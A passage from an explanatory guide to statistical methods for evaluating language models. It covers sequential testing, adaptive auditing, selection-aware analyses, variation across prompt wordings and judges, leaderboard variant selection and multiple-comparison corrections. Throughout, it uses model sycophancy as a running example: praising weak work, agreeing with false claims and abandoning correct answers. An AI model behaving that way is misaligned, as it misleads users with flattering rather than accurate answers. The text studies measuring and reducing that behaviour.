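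A related tool is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. She can check the interval after every item and stop when it is narrow enough. In a preliminary paper, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build such sequences for a new model's score and use older models' results to decide which question to ask next. On some of their synthetic data sets, picking questions at random beat the adaptive strategies. They attribute the adaptive strategies' slow progress to wrong predictions about the new model and very uneven sampling of the questions.

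*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) is more favourable to adaptive sampling. Its method chooses the next prompt to sample according to how uncertain that prompt's score still is. Based on experiments across four case studies, the paper reports needing fewer samples than with uniform sampling. The two findings are compatible because the adaptive rules and the data differ. But random order is easy to explain and sometimes does just as well, so the sycophancy researcher needs a reason to use anything else.

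Adaptive sampling can also change what a result means. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies auditors who search for a model's weaknesses and decide as they go which cases to try and when to stop. An auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Zhou and colleagues instead used e-values, which remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

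Such small numbers can be enough because the hypothesis is demanding. It requires the model to meet a minimum standard in every sizeable subgroup. If the standard is 90% correct responses and an auditor bets that the true figure in some subgroup is 60%, each wrong response multiplies her money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each correct one by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Three wrong responses and one correct one multiply it by about 43. She has then shown that the model falls below the standard in some subgroup, but Zhou and colleagues stress that this kind of sampling can't test the model's average performance. The sycophancy researcher could use it to show that her instruction leaves the model below standard on some topic. To test her claim of a 5 pp average reduction, she needs items that nobody picked for their results.

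### Analyses that take the selection into account

Unlike the previous methods on their own, data carving solves the problem that readers see only the projects that went ahead. It uses the pilot and confirmatory data together, but measures how surprising the result is among studies that would have passed the same selection.

If the researcher's rule was to continue only when the pilot showed a reduction, the p-value for a pooled result z becomes

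$$P(Z\ge z\mid Z_1>0)=2\int_z^\infty\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t/4)\,dt.$$

The formula has a factor of 2 because half of all useless instructions pass the pilot. Φ(t/4) is the probability, from the previous section, that a project with a pooled result of t had a positive pilot. At z = 1.96 the formula gives 3.6%, as in that section. She has to raise the threshold to about 2.12 to bring this down to 2.5%. In the worked example with p-values of 0.10 and 0.02, the pooled Z of 2.30 gives about 0.016, which is weaker than the inverse normal rule's 0.011 and slightly stronger than the 0.02 from the confirmatory run alone.

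The pilot keeps some value because the selection used only the fact that its result was positive, not how large it was. For a true effect of 5 pp, data carving gives the studies that continue a power of about 82%, compared with 81% for the fresh items alone. This gain hardly justifies computing the integral. If the pilot also had 800 items, data carving would raise power from 81% to about 96%, which could well justify the extra work for an expensive evaluation.

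A simple pass mark allows an easier version. If the pass mark is 0.5, the pilot p-values of useless instructions that pass are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The researcher can therefore divide the pilot p-value by 0.5 and put the result into a combination test. The pilot's 0.10 becomes 0.20, and the inverse normal rule gives a combined p-value of 0.014. With a pass mark of 0.20, she would divide by 0.20 instead, and the pilot's 0.10 would become 0.50.

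Like the correction by Schuit and colleagues, these methods require her to have actually followed an exact rule. A rule that she would have ignored if the pilot had been a little worse does not count. If she chose among four wordings, the analysis must also condition on the chosen one having beaten the other three, so she needs their results as well.

### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each effect size was before the data, and updates it. Earlier results can enter through that prior. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian scoring for tests that sample each question repeatedly, supports reusing earlier evidence "when justified". Its method also keeps sampling until the intervals reach a preset width, and declares a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than the usual test because, for two independent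 results with equal standard errors, it requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96.

One way to use a pilot that the researcher doesn't fully trust is to discount it. She counts each pilot item as a fraction a of an item:

$$\hat d=\frac{a\,n_1\hat d_1+n_2\hat d_2}{a\,n_1+n_2}.$$

Here $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ are the measured effects in the pilot and the confirmatory run, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ items. If the pilot showed 14 pp and the confirmatory run 5 pp, the combined estimate is 5.5 pp with the pilot at full weight and 5.3 pp at half weight. The discount makes sense if she suspects that the pilot items or scoring differed somewhat from the final ones. It also reduces the bias from selection, but the formula does not determine how large the discount must be to remove that bias.

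A hierarchical model treats the effects of several variants as related and estimates them together. In the pilot, suppose that four wordings on separate sets of 50 items showed reductions of 14, 6, 2 and −2 pp, an average of 5. If true effects typically vary between wordings by τ = 3 pp, and each pilot has a standard error of σ = 7.1 pp, the model pulls the winner most of the way back to the average:

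$$5+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(14-5)=5+\frac{9}{59}\times 9\approx 6.4.$$

The estimate therefore drops from 14 pp to 6.4 pp. The lower figure is a far better guess for planning the confirmatory run, but it treats the average of 5 as if it were known exactly and depends on the assumed τ. Four wordings are too few to estimate τ with any confidence.

HiBayES applies this idea to language model evaluations in general. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a framework that represents the nested structure of an evaluation and uses related results to inform each estimate, which statisticians call partial pooling. Miller's corrections also account for related items, by widening the standard error, but they don't model the groups.

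Bayesians often argue that selection needs no correction at all. If the pilot results determined which wording went forward, then

$$P(\text{effect}\mid\text{data, selected})=P(\text{effect}\mid\text{data}),$$

because anyone who has all the data already knows which wording was selected. The argument is sound, but it makes two demands. The data must include everything that drove the choice, so the three losing wordings and any abandoned pilots have to be in the model. If she enters only the winner, the equation fails. And the prior must be realistic. With a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible, the 850 pooled items give practically the same interval as naive pooling, and 3.6% of the useless instructions that pass the pilot will still seem to work.

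A sceptical prior guards against this only as far as it matches how often such instructions work. A posterior probability of 97.5% therefore doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 2.5%. ICH holds Bayesian trials to the same principles as other trials, including limits on the chance of erroneous conclusions. To state an error rate for a Bayesian rule, a researcher can simulate the whole procedure, including the pilot, selection and final analysis, on thousands of useless instructions.

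### Decisions that each method permits

The table covers the case where she chose the method before the pilot. In the last column, "started" means all projects and "continued" means only those that reached the confirmatory run.

| Method | Stop after a poor pilot | Take one of several wordings forward | Resize the confirmatory run after the pilot | Add an unplanned run and test again | Projects covered by the 2.5% |
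|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory run alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Continued |
| Combination test | Yes | Yes, with an adjusted pilot p-value | Yes, with the original weights | No | Started |
| Group sequential design | Yes | No | No | No | Started |
| E-values | Yes | Yes, after dividing by the number of wordings | Yes | Yes | Started |
| Data carving | Only by the stated rule | Only by the stated rule, with all results | Only by the stated rule | No | Continued |
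| Bayesian model | Yes, if the model includes stopped pilots | Yes, if the model includes every wording | Yes | Yes | None guaranteed |

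## How should prompt wordings, formats, models and judges be varied?

The researcher has so far taken one wording of her instruction into the confirmatory run. Suppose she instead tests six wordings on the same 800 items and finds these reductions in sycophancy:

| Wording | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 13 pp | 10 pp | 6 pp | 4 pp | 0 pp | −3 pp |

The average is 5 percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Whether these results show that the instruction works depends on what she wants to claim.

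If she had chosen wording C before seeing the results, she can claim a reduction of 6 pp, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.5, and the other five results don't weaken that claim. If she picks wording A because it showed the largest reduction, 13 pp is a slight overestimate. With 800 items per wording, chance explains little of A's lead. The correction that lowered the pilot winner's estimate from 14 pp to 6.4 pp lowers A's only to about 12 pp.

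"Telling a model to avoid sycophancy reduces it" is a claim about the average effect over wordings in general, and six wordings are a small sample. The effects of these six have a standard deviation of 6 pp, so the uncertainty from wording alone gives the average a 95% interval from about −1 to 11 pp. Because this interval includes zero, the results do not support the claim.

A company that lets its customers phrase the instruction themselves needs to know the worst case. Under wording F, sycophancy rose by 3 percentage points. That increase is not significant, but it rules out any claim that all six wordings help, and an untested wording could do worse.

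A company that will choose the wording itself may care only about A, the best wording found. She can tell this company that a search through six wordings found one with an effect of about 12 percentage points, and then check A on fresh items.

Differences of this size occur in practice. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 100 short questions in an exact number of words, phrasing the requirement six ways. Across eleven models, 49.5% of responses complied with "Answer using exactly N words", compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Compliance was 46.9% for another sentence that began with "Avoid", so that word does not fully explain the gap. In a separate test on nine models, compliance was 18 points lower for a positive sentence with the number at the end.

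Zhan and colleagues propose reporting the mean result across wordings, the worst result, and the gap between the best and worst. For the six wordings, the mean is 42.5%, the worst is 28.9% and the gap is 21 points. The wording also affects comparisons between models. Under the most disruptive of Zhan and colleagues' wordings, the order reversed in 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order.

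### Variants as a sample

To claim something about wordings in general, she has to treat wordings as she already treats items, as a random sample from a larger population. The paired difference on item i under wording v is then

$$d_{iv}=\mu+b_i+w_v+e_{iv}.$$

Here μ is now an average over wordings as well as items, $b_i$ is the item's departure from it as before, $w_v$ is the wording's departure, and $e_{iv}$ is everything else, mostly the model's random choice of words. Statisticians call $b_i$ and $w_v$ random effects. If she runs all V wordings on the same n items, the average has a variance of

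$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\tau^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nV},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between wordings. The middle term does not contain n. With τ at 6 pp, three wordings leave a standard error of 6/√3 ≈ 3.5 pp from wording alone, however many items she runs. Twenty leave about 1.3 pp. A τ of 6 pp is not extravagant, since the six compliance rates in the word-count test have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

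The table adds the uncertainty from items and responses, using the earlier variances of 0.10 and 0.15. Every pair has its own fresh response without the instruction.

| Design | Paired differences | Standard error of the average over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 800 items | 800 | 6.3 pp |
| 3 wordings, same 800 items | 2,400 | 3.7 pp |
| 3 wordings, same 8,000 items | 24,000 | 3.5 pp |
| 20 wordings, 40 separate items each | 800 | 2.2 pp |
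| 20 wordings, same 800 items | 16,000 | 1.8 pp |

She can therefore learn more about wordings in general by spreading 800 items over 20 wordings than by running three wordings on 8,000 items. But 40 items per wording are too few to judge any single one.

Three wordings give an even less precise estimate than the table suggests, because she also has to estimate τ from them. A 95% interval then extends 4.3 rather than 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is about 15 pp from wording alone. With 20 wordings, it extends 2.1 standard errors.

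An intervention can fail on some wordings even when its average effect is estimated precisely. If reductions in sycophancy across wordings follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 pp and a standard deviation of 6 pp, about one wording in five makes sycophancy worse. The best and worst effects also depend on how many wordings are tested. On average, the best of three wordings has a true effect of about 10 pp, and the best of 20 about 16 pp. The worst of three has almost no effect, and the worst of 20 increases sycophancy by about 6 pp. A best or worst result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tested.

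All this requires a population of wordings to sample from. She could ask 20 colleagues to write the instruction in their own words, without showing them any results. Twenty paraphrases of her own sentence would probably vary less, and they would represent only ways of rephrasing that sentence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviews 27 papers from leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts. Some researchers had tested several prompts before choosing one. Desai and colleagues point out that such a test finds only the best of an arbitrary set.

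She should treat a variant as fixed when her claim is only about the variants she tested. If her company uses two models, she needs the effect on each of them, and the choice of models adds no sampling error. Answer formats are usually fixed too, because there are few of them and an average over free text and one-word answers doesn't describe any situation a user meets. Format and scoring mattered in Gringras's study. Zhan and colleagues treated wordings as fixed in their main intervals. They resampled providers, models and tasks but kept every wording, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about wordings they didn't write.

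Claims about language models in general are hard to support because nobody can draw models at random. Three models from one provider may also share training data and methods, so they may be no more independent than three test items about the same false claim. Unless a researcher has many models from many providers, it is safer to report each model's results separately and leave the generalisation to the reader.

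### How often plausible set-ups disagree

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one experiment on anchoring in 2,430 ways. Anchoring is people's tendency to move their estimate of a quantity towards a number they have just seen. The versions combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable estimate, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, meaning that the estimate moved away from the number, to above 1.0.

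Some of this spread was expected, because the five questions and three distances change the task itself and any single result contains sampling noise. The two outlier rules also seem to have been applied to the same responses. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and doesn't conclude whether models show anchoring. The exercise does show that a researcher who reports one set-up could have reached the opposite conclusion with another that looks just as reasonable.

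Measuring how often a reasonable choice gives a wrong answer is harder, because it requires knowing the right answer. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used texts that people had already labelled, for example by political position or topic. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with 199 prompts, five to seven per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that two groups of texts differ in how often they carry a particular label. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels and the human labels disagreed about whether a significant difference existed, or about its direction.

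About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference. GPT-4o, the best model overall, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a researcher could get a wrong result by searching through combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination produced a false one. Where there was a true difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference 69.7% of the time and hide a true one 68.1% of the time.

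The 31% is for a set-up picked at random, and the 94.4% is for the worst that can be found. The second figure is less surprising than it looks, because eighteen models with at least five prompts each make at least 90 set-ups per hypothesis. If each set-up had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. GPT-4o's 26% is more worrying, because labels assigned at random gave only 8%. The model's mistakes must often have been more common in one group of texts than in the other.

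These results may overstate the problem. The human labels are also a sample, yet a conclusion counts as wrong whenever the two sets of labels give p-values on opposite sides of the significance threshold, such as 0.04 and 0.06. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they were still frequent far from it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may label more accurately.

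Like these models, the sycophancy judge labels two groups of texts, the responses with the instruction and those without. Checking only the overall share of texts that such a judge flags can miss large errors, as Kotte (2026) shows in *Two Wrongs, No Right*. Three small models labelled tweets as hateful or not, and the true share of hateful tweets was 43.0%. One of them, Zephyr-7B, labelled exactly 43.0% as hateful, yet it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. Another, Mistral-7B, flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets. None of the four prompts that Kotte tried corrected the errors across all three models.

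Even if such a judge errs equally often in both conditions, it shrinks the effect:

$$\text{measured effect}=(1-\text{miss rate}-\text{false alarm rate})\times\text{true effect}.$$

With Zephyr's error rates, the measured difference is 0.445 times the true difference, so a true reduction of 5 percentage points would be measured as 2.2. If the error rates differ between conditions, the measured reduction can be larger or smaller than the true one.

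For this reason she should not average over judges as she does over wordings. Adding a bad judge to a good one makes the measurement worse. She should choose the judge that agrees best with human labels within each condition, and report a second judge as a check.

### How to find three models that agree

Vaccaro imagines a paper that reports consistent evidence of anchoring "across three models from different families". Readers would take this as a sign of robustness, but a researcher with nine models can choose three of them in 84 ways.

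Suppose the sycophancy instruction has an average effect of zero across models, and its true effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 6 pp. With 800 items, each model has a 29% chance of showing a significant reduction. A researcher who names three models in advance will find a significant reduction in all three about 2% of the time. A researcher who tests six models and reports only the successes will have at least three to report about 24% of the time.

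Testing on fresh items would not reveal that she left out results, because the instruction does reduce sycophancy on most of the models she lists, and those results will replicate. Her report gives the false impression that the instruction would also work on the next model, and only the missing results can correct that.

She should therefore list every planned variant before the run and report every one afterwards, with its estimate and interval. If a model returned too many unreadable answers to score, she should keep it in the table and explain why it has no estimate. The report should also list separately the variants she tried and abandoned during the pilot.

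### The best of 27 private variants

The best-known dispute over unreported variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

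Their statistical objection is that the winner's curse inflates the highest score. To measure this on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but the April 2025 version of the paper gives inconsistent results, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

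The site's operators, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the simulated figure depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily. They estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. They pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. They also rejected the charge of secrecy and favouritism, because they had published their policy in March 2024 and any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. In an earlier reply, which the programmer Willison quoted on his blog, they wrote, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly."

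The scores of the two identical copies differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, so LMArena is right that the difference is ordinary noise. But a company can benefit from that noise by testing many variants and choosing the one with the highest score. With intervals as wide as those of the two copies, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes per variant reduce this bias, and fresh votes after the release eventually remove it, as LMArena says.

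Fresh votes do not remove the lead that comes from real differences between variants. LMArena considers that lead a benefit, because the test helped the company find its best model. This is a fair defence of a claim about one named model, but it does not justify comparing companies when one entered the best of 27 attempts and another its only attempt. Publishing only the released model's score does not fix this comparison if the company releases whichever variant scored highest.

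LMArena, now called Arena, announced that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. These new votes amount to a small confirmatory run. Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, also requires the company to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This requirement addresses a separate problem from the same period, when LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Arena, the number of variants still differs from company to company.

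### Building and reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows the estimated effect under every set-up in a stated list, so that readers can see the whole range. The sycophancy researcher first lists her choices and the options she could defend for each. Suppose she has four wordings of the instruction, three models, two answer formats (free text or one word) and two judges. She then removes the combinations that make no sense. One-word answers need no judge, so she has three ways of obtaining a score (free text with either judge, or one word) and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 specifications. She needs 30 sets of 800 responses, 24 with the instruction and six without it. The six serve as the baseline for all four wordings.

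She sorts the 36 estimates from smallest to largest and plots them from left to right, each with its interval. Under the plot she draws a grid with one row per option and marks the options used for each estimate.

The curve's height and slope show the typical effect and how much it depends on her choices. The grid shows which choices matter. Suppose the estimates run from −4 to 15 pp with an average of 5, and the marks for the first judge cluster at the right-hand end. Averages by scoring method make the pattern plain:

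| Scoring method | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Free text, first judge | 9 pp |
| Free text, second judge | 3 pp |
| One-word answers | 3 pp |

She should now read the responses on which the judges disagree. If the first judge counts a polite reservation as disagreement with the user, its 12 estimates are wrong, and the overall average of 5 pp is not a sensible compromise. A specification curve weights every listed option equally, so its results depend on which options she lists. For example, adding five more judges that resemble the first could shift the average.

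Finding 20 significant results out of 36 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the results are far from independent. They share items, baseline responses and judges, so a baseline that happens to contain many sycophantic responses raises the estimates for all four wordings together. If the instruction did nothing, 36 × 0.025 = 0.9 results would be significant on average, whatever the dependence. This guarantees only that the probability of 20 or more significant results is at most 0.9/20 = 4.5%. If the results were independent, that probability would be less than one in a billion billion. The true probability lies somewhere between these extremes, but the count alone isn't enough to determine it.

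To get a valid test, she chooses one summary in advance, such as the median of the 36 estimates, and works out how it would vary if the instruction had no effect. For each item, model and format she has five responses, one without the instruction and one for each wording. If no wording has any effect, these five are interchangeable. A script picks one at random as the baseline and randomly assigns the other four to the wordings, keeping each judge's label with its response. It then recalculates all 36 estimates and their median, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the median is at least as large as the real one. The shuffled data keep the shared items, baselines and labels, so the test accounts for the dependence among the estimates.

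A small p-value shows that at least one wording has an effect in at least one set-up. To show that other wordings would also work, the researcher needs the random-effects model and more than four wordings. Vaccaro suggests fixing both the set of variants and the rule for summarising them before the run. The rule could be a specification curve, hierarchical pooling or the worst case, and each suits a different claim. An average from a hierarchical model would support a claim about typical wordings, while a company that cannot control the wording should ask for the worst case.

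## When must results be corrected for multiple comparisons?

So far the researcher has measured one outcome, the model's agreement with false claims, but sycophancy takes other forms too. Suppose her confirmatory run covers six of them, each with its own 800 items, and gives these results:

| Kind of sycophancy | p-value |
|---|---|
| Praising weak work | 0.004 |
| Agreeing with a false claim | 0.011 |
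| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 0.019 |
| Copying a mistake from the user's message | 0.030 |
| Siding with the user in a dispute | 0.21 |
| Endorsing a risky plan | 0.64 |

These p-values are two-sided, so they count changes in either direction. A two-sided level of 5% sets the same threshold for a reduction as the one-sided 2.5% used in the earlier sections. If the instruction changed nothing, six independent tests at 5% would give at least one false positive 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5% of the time. Whether she has to correct for this depends on what she wants to claim.

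### Two error rates and three methods

A correction can control either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, the set of tests that she considers together. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among her findings. If V is the number of false positives and R the number of findings,

$$\mathrm{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

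The maximum in the second formula sets the share to zero when there are no findings. If no effect is real, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. They differ when some effects are real, because one false positive among 20 findings counts as a complete failure by the first measure but as a 5% share of false findings by the second.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests and a 5% level, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. The six chances of a false positive then add up to at most 5%, so the chance of at least one false positive is also at most 5%, however the tests are related.

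Holm's method controls the same rate and is never stricter. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. To see why the limits can rise, suppose that k of the six effects are zero. When she reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, including that one, so its limit is at most 0.05/k. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these k p-values to fall below 0.05/k, which has a probability of at most 5%.

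The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. A researcher with six p-values compares the smallest with 1/6 of 0.05, the second smallest with 2/6 of 0.05, and so on. She then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and treats that result, and every result with a smaller p-value, as significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
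| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.64 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Findings** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

Holm and Bonferroni give the same result here because the p-value of 0.011 is just above Holm's second limit. If it had been 0.009, Holm would have given two findings and Bonferroni still one.

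Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same four findings as no correction, but only because there are several small p-values. If 0.030 had been the smallest of the six, its limit would have been 0.0083 and she would have had no findings. The method's guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/6 = 2.45. This lowers the first limit to 0.0034, so even the p-value of 0.004 fails.

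Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening. If a pilot sends a useless candidate into the confirmatory run, the researcher wastes 800 items but learns that the candidate doesn't work, whereas she never learns that a candidate she dropped was good. She might therefore allow a rate of 20%. The results in *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* give a reason for lenient screening. Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) compared ways of improving a language model in many languages by training small added modules. They ran a small search over 22 configurations and took the best five into larger runs, where the winner of the search was never the best.

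When she tests the kinds of sycophancy that passed the screening on fresh items, she corrects only for the tests in that run. If four of six kinds passed, her family contains four tests. She would have to account for the other two only if the pilot data also counted towards the result, through the adjusted pilot p-value described earlier.

A researcher making a confirmatory claim should use the Holm correction, because people will quote each finding separately. Suppose she tests an instruction on ten kinds of sycophancy, and it has a large effect on five and none on the other five. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the average share of false findings is only 2.5%, but about 14% of such experiments report at least one effect that does not exist. Holm keeps that figure just under 5%. This matters because a company may read only the result on risky plans, and if that result is false, it will be misled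 even if all the others are true.

### Which tests belong to one family?

Deciding what counts as a family is harder than the arithmetic. Three of the six kinds of sycophancy concern facts (false claims, abandoned answers and copied mistakes), and three concern the user's feelings or plans. If she treats these as two families of three and applies Holm to each, all three factual results pass, since their p-values of 0.011, 0.019 and 0.030 are below Holm's thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the praise result passes in the other family, so she now has four findings instead of one. The division is reasonable, but it raises the chance of at least one false positive across the two families from 5% to nearly 10%.

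The results that depend on this choice include the one she cares about most, agreement with false claims. It fails in a family of six, passes in a family of three, and needs no correction if she named it beforehand as her only main outcome. She therefore has to choose the family before she sees the results, by writing down the sentence she hopes to publish and asking which results would let her publish it.

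If she claims that "the instruction reduces at least one kind of sycophancy", any one of the six results would support the claim. That gives her six chances of a false positive, and she must correct for all of them. The same applies if she plans to put whichever result looks best in the headline. Runs that she abandoned and redesigned after a failure add more chances, which the next section covers.

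If the researcher claims that "the instruction reduces all six kinds", she needs no correction, because all six tests must succeed to support the claim. If the claim is false, at least one effect is zero or in the wrong direction, and the test of that effect has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, whatever the other tests show. However, requiring all six to succeed reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all six succeed only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all six, she would need about 1,410 items per test instead of 785.

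She can also test in a fixed order. She tests the first hypothesis at the full 5%, goes on to the second only if the first succeeds, and stops at the first failure. She can get a false positive only if she gets one on the first hypothesis in the order whose effect is zero, so the family-wise rate is at most 5%. If she puts the three factual kinds first and then praise, disputes and plans, she gets four findings, each tested at the full 5%, and stops at disputes, where the p-value is 0.21. If she had put disputes first, she would have none. This method works best when she can guess which effects are real, and a pilot is a good basis for that guess.

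### How three studies drew the line

Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, preregistered a test that nine results all had to pass. Young children tend to assume that an unfamiliar word refers to an object they cannot yet name. Cacioli asked whether small language models trained on speech to children learn the same tendency. If they do, naming one of two familiar objects should make the model less likely to use that name again. In a pilot, naming an object made its name more likely, so Cacioli preregistered that effect as the hypothesis.

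Cacioli trained 45 models, with five random starts for each combination of three sizes and three training lengths. The hypothesis counted as confirmed only if the effect was significant in all nine combinations, and it was. In each combination, naming the object raised the probability of its name in 85 to 100 of 100 cases.

A second hypothesis shows that a correction can make significance impossible in a small design. For each of nine combinations, Cacioli compared two conditions across the five random starts. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, when all five point in the predicted direction, is (1/2)⁵ = 0.031, and all nine combinations reached it. If the claim had needed only one of the nine to succeed, the Bonferroni threshold would have been 0.0056, which five random starts can never reach. Even correcting for two hypotheses would have made success impossible, because the threshold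 would have been 0.025.

Cacioli applied no correction across the four hypotheses, arguing that each made a different theoretical prediction. This is defensible because the paper reports all four, and the fourth followed from the first. Cacioli's description of the third as "partially confirmed" is harder to defend. The hypothesis required the effect to grow with every repetition of the name in more than half of the cases in all nine combinations, and one combination reached only 12 of 25. It therefore failed under the preregistered rule. Requiring only eight successes out of nine would be a different test, with a higher error rate. The trend was still positive and significant in every combination, but that is a weaker claim.

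*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used both an all-must-pass rule and a fixed order. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it, a model with downloadable weights, small puzzles with two possible paths. Sion then tested whether a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity, could identify a particular step on the path the model had not chosen. The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat each of four simpler methods. Three further tests, which could have supported a stronger claim, would follow only if it did.

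On 293 pairs of puzzles, the probe got both puzzles in a pair right 2.0% of the time, while a method that used only features of the puzzle's text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. The probe did significantly better than only one of the four simpler methods, one that got no pairs right. If one success out of four had been enough, Sion could have claimed that the model represents the path it rejects. Under the actual rule, the hypothesis failed, and Sion did not run the three further tests. The paper uses Holm's method only for two secondary tests, neither of which succeeded.

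Srivastava and colleagues needed a correction because they wanted to rank systems. In their final stage, they compared all 28 pairs of eight systems (the original model and seven adapted versions) and applied the Holm correction to the 28 p-values. To be significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/28 = 0.0018. If they had wanted to know only whether each adaptation improved on the original, they would have made seven comparisons, and the threshold for the smallest p-value would have been 0.05/7 = 0.0071.

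They grouped 224 tests into eight families, one for each combination of four benchmarks and two training conditions. This grouping suits claims such as "system A beats system B on reading comprehension", but not the claim that A beats B in at least one of the eight families, because the chance of a false positive in at least one of them can be as high as 40%.

### The case against routine correction

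Some researchers, particularly in epidemiology, object to routine correction. They argue that also measuring praise doesn't weaken the evidence that the instruction reduces agreement with false claims, because the model's responses to those claims are the same either way. In their view, correction penalises a researcher for being thorough, and she could avoid it by publishing six papers with one result each. They add that the family-wise rate rests on the hypothesis that every effect is zero, which people rarely believe.

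They also point out that a correction makes researchers miss real effects. With 800 items per test, a Bonferroni correction for six tests reduces the power to detect a 5 pp effect from 81% to 58%.

The first objection is right about separate questions. If she fixed all six hypotheses beforehand, reports all six results and makes no claim that rests on whichever succeeded, readers can interpret each p-value without correction. The 0.011 is the same evidence whatever else she measured. The correction becomes necessary when she chooses her claim based on the results. She would then have concluded that "the instruction reduces sycophancy" after a lucky result on any of the six tests, so the error rate for that claim has to include all six. Publishing the results in six papers would not change that rate, but it would make it harder for readers to see.

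She can usually recover the lost power by adding items, since about 1,210 per test restore 80% power at the Bonferroni threshold. When items are easy to add, she has little reason to argue for a smaller family of tests to keep a result significant.

### Tests that share items or models

The 26.5% chance of at least one false positive given at the start of this section assumes independent tests, which is realistic when each kind of sycophancy has its own items. The chance is usually lower when tests share data. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions. Each model takes part in three of the tests, so a model that scores high by chance can produce several false positives at once. False positives therefore tend to occur in groups, which lowers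 the chance of having any.

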